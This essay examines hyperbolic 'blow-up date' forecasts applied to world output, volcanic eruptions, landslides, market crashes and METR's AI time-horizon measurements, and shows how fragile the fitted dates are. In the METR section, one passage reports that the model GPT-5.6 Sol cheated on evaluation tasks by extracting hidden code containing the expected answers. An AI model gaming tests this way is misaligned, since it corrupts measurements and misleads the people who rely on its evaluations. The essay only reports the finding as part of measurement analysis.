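Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has raised two objections to the view that growth has been hyperbolic throughout history. He argues that the ancient figures are too unreliable to reveal a growth law, and that the apparent law may come mostly from the industrial revolution, which would then be a single event instead of part of a steady acceleration.

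Roodman's series allows a rough check. The table shows average growth in world output over successive periods.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000 to 1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.52% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913 to 2019 | 3.1% |

From the last millennium BCE to 1500–1700, typical output rose about eightfold but its growth rate rose only by about half, which implies an exponent e of about 0.2. From 1500–1700 to the period after 1913, output rose about 43-fold and its growth rate about 17-fold, which implies an e of about 0.75. At the recent growth rate g of 3.5% a year, the time to blow-up, T = 1/(e g), is about 150 years with the first exponent and 38 with the second. Garfinkel is right that much of the evidence for strong feedback comes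 from the industrial period.

Data from the earliest period support the opposite conclusion. Comparing 10,000–5000 BCE with 1500–1700 gives an e of about 0.7, without any industrial data. But the growth rate for those first 5,000 years depends almost entirely on two population estimates, 4 million and 5 million. If the first estimate were 3 million, the calculated growth rate would be more than twice as high.

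Roodman tested the effect of such errors by shifting the historical figures in proportion to their uncertainty. Cutting the most ancient figures by 63%, and later ones by progressively less, moved the median blow-up year from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way, by up to a factor of 2.7, moved it to 2043. This suggests that a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the past would have little effect on the date. The test did not cover irregular errors, such as one missed boom or collapse, which would change the growth rates of neighbouring periods in opposite directions.

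Another reply to Garfinkel is that he concentrated on whether the growth rate was proportional to output (e = 1). Evidence against e = 1 is not evidence against e = 0.5, which also produces a blow-up. This is correct, but it supports the existence of a blow-up date better than any particular date, because halving e doubles the remaining time at a given growth rate.

Using another output series does not solve the problem. DeLong (1998) estimated ancient incomes from a relationship between income and population growth that held from roughly 1850 to 1950. Roodman points out that the world was leaving the Malthusian pattern in that period, so the relationship may not apply to earlier millennia. DeLong also quadrupled growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no similar adjustment for earlier times. Johansen and Sornette used a DeLong series they received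 from the economist Robin Hanson, so the studies of world output share much of their data.

### A few exponentials instead of a hyperbola

Robin Hanson has an alternative explanation for the long acceleration. Hanson (2000) uses DeLong's preferred series, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. Roodman describes the model as a sum of several exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. The fastest-growing components start tiny, then overtake the slower ones, producing the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions.

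An economy whose parts grow at different constant rates can look hyperbolic for a time. If one part grows at 0.1% a year and another, starting at a thousandth of its size, grows at 3%, total growth starts at about 0.1%. After 238 years the two parts are equal in size, and the total growth rate g is 1.55% a year and rising by k = 0.021 percentage points a year. The formulas T = g/k and m = g²/k then give a blow-up 74 years later with an exponent of 1.1, close to the simple hyperbola's exponent of 1, even though growth in this economy never exceeds 3%.

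In Hanson's account, recent steady growth is normal because the industrial component now dominates. His model has no blow-up date, but by extending the pattern of earlier revolutions, he projects a new growth mode in which the economy doubles in a matter of days. Roodman notes that an endless series of faster modes would produce a singularity again. Even the forecast of one more mode depends on very few past transitions, so its timing is at least as uncertain as the dates from fitted hyperbolas.

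Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the feedback between output and population weakened, and that this can explain both the long acceleration and the roughly constant growth in income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. After the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies became richer, extra output no longer led to a larger population.

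This fits the population record better than a permanent hyperbola, and it helps explain why a growth law can hold for millennia and then fail within a generation. Roodman would also caution against treating recent steady growth as a law. US income per person has grown about 1.7% a year on average since 1820, even though US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He finds no simple theory that predicts such steady growth, and thinks it could be a temporary pause in a longer acceleration or a transition to slower growth.

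Even if rapid acceleration returned, the blow-up date might not mark a boom. Roodman simulated an economy that uses up the natural resources it depends on as it grows. Output began to explode as before, but resources then collapsed and drove output to zero.

### How the dates moved

The published blow-up dates for population have moved steadily later. The 1960 fit gave 2027, Johansen and Sornette's free fit gave 2078, and Roodman's model, fitted to population instead of output, gave a median of 2175 with a standard error of 48 years. Some of this difference comes from changes in method, but Roodman's output model also gave a later date when only the data changed. With data up to 2000, its median blow-up year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047.

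To remove differences in method, the next table applies T = 1/(e g) to each decade's average growth rate in Roodman's series, counting T from the middle of the decade. The exponent e is fixed at 1.01 for population, as in the 1960 paper, and at 0.55 for output, the value Roodman prefers.

| Period | Population growth | Implied blow-up | Output growth | Implied blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.9% | 2008 | 4.6% | 1995 |
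| 1960–1970 | 1.9% | 2016 | 4.9% | 2002 |
| 1970–1980 | 1.8% | 2029 | 3.8% | 2023 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.7% | 2043 | 3.0% | 2045 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 2064 | 3.0% | 2054 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.2% | 2085 | 3.8% | 2053 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.1% | 2101 | 3.5% | 2066 |

If growth had followed a hyperbola, each column would show roughly the same date throughout. Instead, the implied date for population moved 93 years later in about 60 years, and the one for output moved 71 years later. Output growth picked up in the 2000s, and its implied date stopped receding for that decade. A longer recovery could bring that date closer again, but only if the growth rate kept rising, because at a constant growth rate the implied date moves one year later every year.

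## Dates fitted before eruptions, landslides and market crashes

World population and world output each have only one history to check a fitted date against, but rock fractures, landslides, eruptions and market crashes happen repeatedly. Researchers have fitted curves with a finite blow-up date to the build-up before many of these events, and can compare the fitted dates with what happened.

### The failure forecast method

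A rock under load usually cracks many times before it breaks, and the cracks tend to come faster as the break approaches. Instruments on volcanoes and unstable slopes often record a similar acceleration in small earthquakes or ground movement. Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions*, proposed that the acceleration of such a signal is proportional to a power of its rate. If y is the rate, this is again dy/dt = a y^(1+e), so y = C (t_c − t)^(−m). The forecast date of failure is t_c, when the rate would become infinite, but the real rate stays finite because the rock breaks or the volcano erupts first.

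Researchers commonly take m to be about 1. The inverse of the rate then falls along a straight line, and the forecast date is where the line reaches zero. Suppose a hillside is creeping downhill at these speeds:

| Day | Movement, mm a day | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.020 |

The inverse falls by 0.010 every ten days, so it reaches zero on day 50. A forecaster on day 30 would have 20 days' warning.

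With noisier readings, the forecast depends on the assumed exponent. On day 30 the movement is growing by 5% a day, so the time to failure, T = 1/(e g), is 20 days if e = 1 but 40 days if e = 0.5. If the acceleration is exponential, there is no failure date. *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes* (Bell, Greenhough and colleagues, 2011) treats exponential and power-law acceleration as the two main competing hypotheses.

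### Why the fitted line reaches zero too early

Researchers had used the method for more than twenty years before Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) ran what was apparently the first formal test of its accuracy, in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*. They simulated 200 records of strain (the stretching or squeezing of rock), each with a small measurement error, m = 0.8 and failure on day 1,000. In the last third of the record, the method gave too early a date in every simulation, and its date was still too early on the day of failure.

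The trouble comes from taking the inverse of noisy readings. Suppose each reading on the hillside is equally likely to be 10 mm a day too high or too low. On day 0 the instrument shows 10 or 30 instead of 20. The inverses, 0.100 and 0.033, average 0.067 instead of 0.050. On day 30 the same error raises the average inverse only from 0.020 to 0.021. The early end of the line moves up much more than the late end, so the line is too steep and reaches zero on about day 44 instead of day 50.

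Bell and colleagues recommend a generalized linear model instead. It still assumes that y^(−e) falls in a straight line, but it fits the resulting curve to the measured rates themselves, using an error distribution that suits the data, normal for strain and Poisson for earthquake counts. Under a Poisson distribution, a daily count with an expected value of 25 typically varies by about 5.

Both methods were tested on 1,000 simulated sequences, with forecasts made on days 750, 850 and 950. The new method's average error was close to zero, and its forecasts varied much less than the other method's. Its predicted dates were less precise for earthquakes than for strain, because the earthquake records had fewer data points and more random variation. The exponent was known in advance in every simulation.

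The real examples were two laboratory experiments, in which sandstone slowly deformed until it broke, and the earthquakes before the September 1989 eruption of Mount Etna. The new method did better than the inverse-rate line on all three. But at Etna both methods predicted dates that were too early, and the inverse-rate line routinely gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made.

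All three tests were done in hindsight. The fits to the laboratory data used only the final third of each record, but a forecaster watching the rock would not have known when that third began. In the strain experiment, the researchers also chose m = 1 by examining the entire sequence. The improvement over the old method is convincing, but a live forecast would probably be less accurate.

### How late a useful forecast arrives

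Some of the uncertainty comes from the curve itself, and a better method of fitting cannot remove it. Bell, Naylor and Main measured this uncertainty in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013). They simulated earthquakes that followed the power law exactly, so the only error came from estimating the parameters from one random sequence. Their results are therefore an upper limit on forecast accuracy.

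One example has 500 days of earthquakes before an eruption, with forecasts made 25 days before the end. By then, a rate that follows the simple hyperbola is already 20 times its starting value. Even so, one forecast in ten was wrong by more than 8 days when the exponent was known, and by more than 18 days when it also had to be estimated. With errors that large, some forecasts would have put the eruption less than a week away and others more than six weeks away.

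The 2013 study concludes that large errors and false alarms are inherent in the mathematics of the power law. It also found that real records depart systematically from the ideal curve and give larger errors than the simulations, especially close to the eruption, when the dates should in theory be most precise. The researchers attribute the departures to several processes acting at once.

Changes in the instruments and double-counted data can also create an apparent acceleration, which no refinement of the fitted curve can correct. The news report *Earthquakes are not enough warning for some volcanic eruptions* (2013) describes work by Bell and Christopher Kilburn on the Hawaiian volcano Kilauea. Earlier analyses had shown earthquakes increasing before eruptions when no increase had taken place, because more sensitive equipment recorded more of the small earthquakes in later years and the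 analyses counted some data twice.

### Forecasts made before the event

*Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) notes that most applications of the failure forecast method have been retrospective. In a retrospective study, the researcher knows that a failure occurred and can choose a record that leads up to it. Accelerations that faded without an eruption may never enter the sample.

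*Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method* (Boué, Lesage and colleagues, 2015) uses a Bayesian approach designed for live forecasting, which can express each forecast as a probability distribution over dates. As more earthquakes occur, a forecaster can check whether the distribution narrows around one date or keeps moving.

A forecast made beforehand can still be hard to evaluate. *First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement* (2020) examines Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater in Italy where the ground has been rising since 2005, slowly but at an increasing rate. The study used readings from 2011 to 2020 at eleven GPS stations to give a range of future failure times. It describes treating these as eruption dates as speculative, since t_c is only the time at which the extrapolated signal would diverge. If a date passed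 without an eruption, either the curve or its assumed link to eruptions might have been wrong.

### The log-periodic model of market crashes

In a stock-market bubble, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further. The physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues describe this with a curve called the log-periodic power law. If p is the price and T is the time left until t_c, the expected log price is

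log p = A + B T^β + C T^β cos(ω log T − φ)

The exponent β, written m in Sornette's papers, lies between 0 and 1, and B is negative. Without the cosine term, the log price rises ever more steeply towards A, so the price is finite at t_c and only its growth rate becomes infinite. With β = 1/3, a typical value in past bubbles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.6 each time T halves, whereas in a hyperbola it doubles.

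The other three parameters add oscillations around the rising curve. C sets their size, ω their spacing and φ where they start. The oscillations are evenly spaced in log T, so in calendar time each one is shorter than the last by a factor of exp(2π/ω). Filimonov and colleagues report that ω has averaged about 6.35 in past bubbles, which makes the factor about 2.7.

These oscillations give a second way to estimate the date. Suppose the price peaks three times, with 269 days between the first and second peaks and 100 days between the second and third. If each gap is the previous gap divided by 2.69, the remaining gaps are 37 days, 14 days, 5 days and so on, which add up to 59 days. The blow-up date is therefore 59 days after the third peak. This is the same kind of sum that gave a date from shrinking doubling times.

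Sornette and Johansen argue in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that a fit can "lock-in" on the oscillations, while a plain power law is very sensitive to noise. The argument is sound if the price does oscillate in this way, but the estimate is also sensitive to errors. If the second gap in the example were 110 days instead of 100, the blow-up date would move 27 days later. Ordinary prices also rise and fall constantly, so a curve with seven adjustable parameters may fit oscillations that arose by chance.

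The date t_c also has a looser meaning for a market than for a breaking rock. In the model, herding among traders makes a crash more likely as t_c approaches, and prices rise faster to compensate investors for the risk. The crash can come before t_c, or the bubble can end in slower growth without a crash. A forecast that counts any of these outcomes as a success is easier to get right than one that names the day of a crash.

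### How much the price record says about the date

The main test case has been the crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 20% in a day. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), by the economist James Feigenbaum, examined the index's daily changes before the crash and found that the log-periodic oscillations were not statistically significant if he left out the last year of data.

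Sornette and Johansen replied that by leaving out the last year of data, he had discarded the most informative part of the record. They are right that a singularity shows most clearly near its date, but a forecaster trying to give a year's warning would not have had that data either. They agreed that a prediction so far ahead was not warranted, and said their own predictions had used data ending at most a few months before t_c.

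Chang and Feigenbaum (2006), in *A Bayesian analysis of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, then asked how much the same market data should change a forecaster's beliefs. As in the 2001 study, they fitted daily returns instead of price levels. A randomly wandering price can closely match a smooth curve for long stretches, so a good fit to the level can be misleading. A 2004 version of the paper gives the detailed results.

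Fits to the price level from January 1983 to the end of September 1987 put t_c at 20 October 1987, one day after the crash. The estimate depended on the starting date, since a fit to data from 1980 to 1987 put t_c eight months later, at 23 June 1988.

Chang and Feigenbaum's Bayesian analysis used daily prices from January 1983 to 16 October 1987, the last trading day before the crash. Under their broad prior, the mean wait until t_c was 100 trading days. The posterior was similar over most of its range but made the very earliest dates less likely, and it peaked about 20 trading days after the data ended. For the size, spacing and phase of the oscillations, the posterior was essentially identical to the prior. The oscillations were supposed to fix the date, but nearly five years of prices added almost no information about them.

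They also compared the model with a simpler one that had no accelerating or oscillating term. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the log-periodic model divided by their probability under the simpler one, with each averaged over that model's prior. The broad prior gave a Bayes factor of 0.75, slight evidence against the log-periodic model. A second prior, concentrated around the values from the earlier curve fits, gave 0.0066 when the researchers measured time in calendar days, strong evidence against the model with those values.

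Both figures leave out the model's prediction that a crash becomes more likely near t_c. When Chang and Feigenbaum included the crash itself, the first Bayes factor rose to 1.96, which is weak support and comes from the timing of a single crash. The oscillation parameters remained as uncertain as before.

Chang and Feigenbaum acknowledge that these results count against only one explanation of log-periodic prices. The results also depend on the model's assumption that a random rise or fall in the price has a permanent effect. Later researchers have found that deviations from the fitted curve tend to fade, which makes it easier to recover a curve from the data.

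### Errors even when the crash model is true

David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano made that more favourable assumption in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*. They first fitted the model to the 834 days before the 1987 crash in the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index. Some combinations of parameters affected the quality of the fit at least a billion times as strongly as others. When they fitted the log price, the combination with the least effect was almost entirely t_c.

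They then generated 1,000 artificial price series from the model, with noise similar to that around the 1987 fit. Averaged over all the series, the estimated date settled on the true date about 60 trading days before it. A real forecaster has only one series, and for a single series the standard deviation of the estimated date was about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days left, the 95% range therefore runs from the present day to 120 trading days ahead. They chose the 1987 crash because the model fits it better than other crashes, so real forecasts are likely to be less accurate.

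The 2013 earthquake simulations gave a result very close to the one for volcanoes. If their errors were roughly normal, an error of more than 18 days in one forecast in ten would mean a standard deviation of about 11 days, or 44% of the 25 days remaining. With a known exponent, the figure falls to about 19%. The closeness of 44% to the volcano figure of a half is partly a coincidence of the chosen settings. But the two models are quite different, and each left an error of nearly half the remaining time when it was fitted to data it had generated itself and the exponent was unknown.

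The oscillations do not seem to make the fitted date much more precise. When *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* dropped them and fitted real prices with the power law alone, the date was only slightly less precise. For the crashes the paper examined, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fit locks on to the oscillations.

### The reply with modified profile likelihood

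Filimonov and colleagues address this problem by using the modified profile likelihood described earlier to give a range of dates. Their main example is the Shanghai stock index, which rose by about 150% in a year, peaked on 12 June 2015 and had lost 32% by 8 July.

For the 180 days up to the peak, ordinary least squares gave two possible dates, 8 July and 18 June, with nearly equal sums of squared errors (0.0597 and 0.0604). Under the plain profile likelihood, the June date was 0.64 times as likely as the July one. Correcting for uncertainty in the other parameters reversed the order, making the July date 0.91 times as likely as the June one. The difference would have mattered to an investor, because by 8 July the market had already fallen to its first low.

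The estimated dates also depended on the length of the record. Fits to windows of up to 160 days put t_c close to the peak. Windows of 180 to 350 days mostly put it either 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days after the peak, and longer windows gave no stable date. Estimates from windows of different lengths had converged when the prices were artificial, so Filimonov and colleagues suspect that they differ for real prices because the model only approximates how prices behave.

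They report better results at some earlier dates. For the S&P 500, nearly all window lengths gave October 1987 as early as mid-April, about six months before the crash. For the US technology bubble, windows of 100 to 350 days ending on 9 February 2000 correctly gave April 2000, but analyses on other dates were unusable or gave a different date. For Shanghai, windows of 400 to 500 days gave the June peak by April 2015.

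The 1987 result is surprisingly good. On artificial prices with little noise, the same method could not identify the date 192 or 161 days ahead, though partly because the search stopped at 150 days. Success at a similar distance in a real market may be partly due to luck, or to choosing a bubble that the model was already known to fit. All three examples are well-known bubbles analysed afterwards. Sornette's group also warned about the Chinese market before its 2015 crash, which is better evidence, but one successful warning isn't enough to estimate how often such warnings are wrong.

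Testing whether the model's pattern warns of crashes requires searching the whole record, including the periods without crashes. Chang and Feigenbaum cite a study that fitted the model to every 750-day window of the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. When the fitted parameters matched a selected profile, a crash followed within a year 54.1% of the time. This suggests that the pattern may give some warning of a crash within a year, but not of its date. However, neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so a single crash can account for many apparent successes.

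The definition of a crash can change a model's measured accuracy just as much. Another group had claimed few false alarms because all five bubbles they identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 preceded well-known crashes. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* instead counted every fall of more than 15% within twelve weeks as a crash. There were twelve such crashes, and only two of the five bubbles preceded one. By that standard, the model had three false alarms and missed ten crashes.

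### What makes a failure easier to date

Frequent readings close to the failure help most in predicting its date. A volcano observatory can count earthquakes every day until the eruption, by which time the rate may have risen many times over. The material also matters. In *Heterogeneity*, Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015) made samples containing different amounts of gas and found that the failure time was much easier to predict in the less uniform ones. Presumably, a nearly uniform sample cracks too little before it breaks to show a clear acceleration.

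Knowing the exponent m cuts the error by more than half in the 2013 simulations, but m varies from case to case. In the tests by Bell and colleagues, it was 1.0 and 0.9 in the two sandstone experiments and 0.6 at Etna. Since T = m/g, a forecaster who used 1.0 at Etna would have predicted a 67% longer wait for the eruption than one who used 0.6. Physics can suggest a plausible range for m, but a precise value usually has to come from earlier failures of the same kind.

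When a system fails repeatedly, a forecaster may not need to fit a singularity. In *Predictability of volcano eruption*, Grasso and Zaliapin (2004) studied 15 eruptions of one volcano and raised a five-day alarm whenever the earthquake rate, averaged over five days, was high enough. The alarms caught 65% of the eruptions and were on less than 20% of the time. Random alarms covering the same amount of time would have caught about 20%. The method used neither an exponent nor a fitted date, but it raised many false alarms, and its five-day settings were those that worked best on this same record.

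*Forecasting deflation, intrusion and eruption at inflating volcanoes* also forecasts when a finite threshold will be reached, rather than when a quantity would become infinite. The ground above a volcano often swells as magma collects below, then sinks rapidly when the magma escapes. The method combines current monitoring data with a statistical description of the threshold at which an eruption starts. Past episodes can show how much that threshold varies.

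A single historical growth curve has none of these advantages. World output has only a few reliable readings per century for most of its history, and the exponent must be estimated from the same record as the date. The separate societies that Kremer compared provide some repetition, but none reached a blow-up, so they cannot show how close to t_c the curve remains valid, as repeated laboratory tests on sandstone can.

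## Hyperbolic curves fitted to AI measurements

AI progress, like world output, has only one history, but its measurements are recent and frequent. Since 2025 several people have fitted hyperbolas to them, mostly to the time horizons that METR publishes. These horizons have lately doubled about every four months, which is close to the growth rate in the 15-reading example. The data also cover only a few years, so we should expect the same difficulty locating the blow-up date.

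### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records whether each attempt succeeds. To find how long a task takes a skilled person, METR usually pays people to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without such times, a researcher estimates the length. The shortest task takes one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours.

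A March 2026 analysis by METR gives a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on a task of length t as (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR finds the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. With h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, for example, the model succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks.

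METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which assumes exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

Single readings are imprecise. METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ranges for earlier models extended about a factor of two each way. These ranges correspond to an error σ of about 0.35 for the earlier models and 0.6 for Opus 4.5, compared with the 0.5 assumed in the 15-reading example. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

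### A fit with a date in November 2025

In August 2025, just after METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5, a forecaster posting online fitted the hyperbola y = C (t_c − t)^(−m) to the time horizons METR had measured. The forecaster fixed m at each whole number from 1 to 5 and got five blow-up dates, t_c. The last column of the table gives the horizon that each fitted curve implies for a model released in early February 2026.

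| Exponent m | Blow-up date | Days after the date above | Horizon in early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | | already infinite |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 181 | 20.9 hours |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 193 | 10.0 hours |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 195 | 8.2 hours |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 196 | 7.4 hours |
| exponential | never | | 5.6 hours |

The dates are evenly spaced because T = m/g. The exponential that best fits the same horizons grows at 1.84 a year, and all five hyperbolas grow at about that rate in spring 2025. Each extra unit of m should therefore add 1/1.84 of a year, or 198 days, and the actual gaps approach that figure.

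The fit kept improving as m rose to 40, which by the same rule would put the blow-up around 2047. The forecaster set such values aside because exponents in physical systems are usually near 1, and because the blow-up should come within a few months of models managing month-long tasks. With m = 5, that gap is already a year. These assumptions, rather than the measured horizons, limited m to 3 and the date to November 2026.

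The post also claimed that even the simple hyperbola had a third of the exponential's squared error. Another reader checked the code and found that it had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. That scoring usually makes a fit to logarithms look worse. With both curves fitted to the raw horizons, the exponential's total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with m = 2 (0.209 in a later run). The exponential also fit better when both were fitted on the log scale. The forecaster accepted the correction and withdrew the claim.

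*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running tracker, similarly reports that an exponential fit the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. This can only apply to hyperbolas with a small exponent, since those with a large exponent are almost exponential.

Three of the five dates have now passed. The first was wrong, since METR published a finite horizon for Opus 4.5 six weeks later. On 8 May 2026, two days after the second date, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a warning that the test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR therefore could not check whether the model's horizon was infinite.

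Five days after the third date, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

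### Why the newest readings matter most

All five hyperbolas pass within about five minutes of GPT-5's measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. They separate only afterwards, so measurements of later models are the most useful for estimating the exponent. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a good test because the curves are well apart by then.

METR's standard method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In the table, this lies between the curves that blow up in May and November 2026. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, slightly below the curve that blows up in December 2027. If METR also adjusts for errors in the task lengths, the estimate is 5 hours 20 minutes, which is below the exponential. Depending on the analysis, one model's results fit a blow-up in 2026, one in late 2027 or none at all. (METR revised its set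 of tasks in January 2026, so the comparison with the older curves is approximate.)

When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the gap exists mostly because a few tasks can change the result considerably. *How to game the METR plot* makes the same point about earlier measurements, which had only 14 tasks in the most relevant range of lengths, so passing one or two more would have noticeably raised a model's horizon.

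The lack of very long tasks also means that a strong model's horizon rises when it fails a few very easy ones. These failures flatten the fitted success curve, and with no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it, the flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. To test this, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

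Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the highest readings. METR finds that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. A statistician who works with METR said that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. METR's rough correction for such errors lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% but has little effect on models before Opus 4.5.

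An error that scales every model's horizon by the same factor would not change the estimated blow-up date. Halving all the horizons, for example, lowers the whole curve on a log scale but leaves its slope g and curvature k unchanged, so T = g/k stays the same. An error confined to the latest readings does change the curvature. In the 15-reading example, lowering only the last reading by 40% moves the estimated blow-up from 5 years after mid-record to 8.7. Lowering the last three readings by 40% moves it to more than 21 years after mid-record.

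METR made a mistake of this kind. Until March 2026, its program included a penalty that made all the success curves too flat, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Correcting the mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

Scoring has become another source of error. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating by the model, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software.

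### Four curves that fit equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) analysed the individual task results with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, as if the models were students sitting an exam. Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

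Moss modeled the growth of ability over time with four curves. The straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. The table gives the average forecast date for two levels of the 50% horizon, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Moss took the 125-year level from the AI Futures forecasting group, which associates it with an automated coder.

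| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

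The four shapes describe the existing data about equally well. Moss scored each one on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. All four had an average squared error of 0.067 in their predicted probabilities.

An updated version of the analysis added GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and all the results from METR's revised tasks. After a METR researcher pointed out that older data existed, Moss added models going back to 2019. The scores then differed by only about 3 points, although the early models created a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well.

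None of these four shapes has a blow-up date, not even the quadratic, in which growth keeps accelerating. Moss also tried a model with a finite-time singularity, but the posterior for the date hardly moved from the prior. Moss attributes this to the data containing almost no information about the date. A very narrow prior could produce the same result, and Moss did not test different priors, but Moss's explanation is more likely because an exponential fits as well as the accelerating curves.

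The credible intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. Moss acknowledges this and says it could make a big difference.

### An S-curve fitted to the same horizons

Data that cannot exclude a blow-up may not exclude a slowdown either. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow.

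The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This repeats the mismatch in the August 2025 post, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons and the comparison used the raw horizons. Ge and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. They say continued exponential growth is plausible and that their aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are.

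Measurements of later models are strong evidence against this curve. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The curve passes close to the readings, and GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes two months after the steepest point, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and even the lowest of METR's noise-adjusted estimates, 5 hours 9 minutes, is above the ceiling.

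Ge and colleagues also fitted a more plausible version that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's ability and one for its ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train directly in 2024. The fitted curves are steepest on 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A series of such improvements can look exponential as long as a new one starts whenever the last one fades. If no new one starts, growth levels off.

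The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the good results from early 2026 do not count against it. The exponential growth that Newsroom America reports in November is the first relevant evidence, and it favours METR's exponential. Models released over the following year will provide a much better test of the two-part curve, because the two curves' predictions move further apart.

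### A horizon measured against people

Whether a curve looks hyperbolic can also depend on the measure. METR's 50% horizon uses the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) instead measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR paid. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

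The article compared an exponential and a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which sum to 1 and are higher for curves that fit better, with a penalty for extra parameters. The hyperbola received a weight of 0.99 for the human-relative horizon but only 0.45 for the 50% horizon. The comparison left out the two oldest AI models, and the article cautions that the result is sensitive to which models are included.

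There is a good mathematical reason for the human-relative horizon to blow up. For both people and models, METR's formula makes the logarithm of the odds of success fall along a straight line as the logarithm of task length increases. If the two lines are log-odds = α − b log₂ t, they cross where

log₂ t = (α_model − α_human)/(b_model − b_human)

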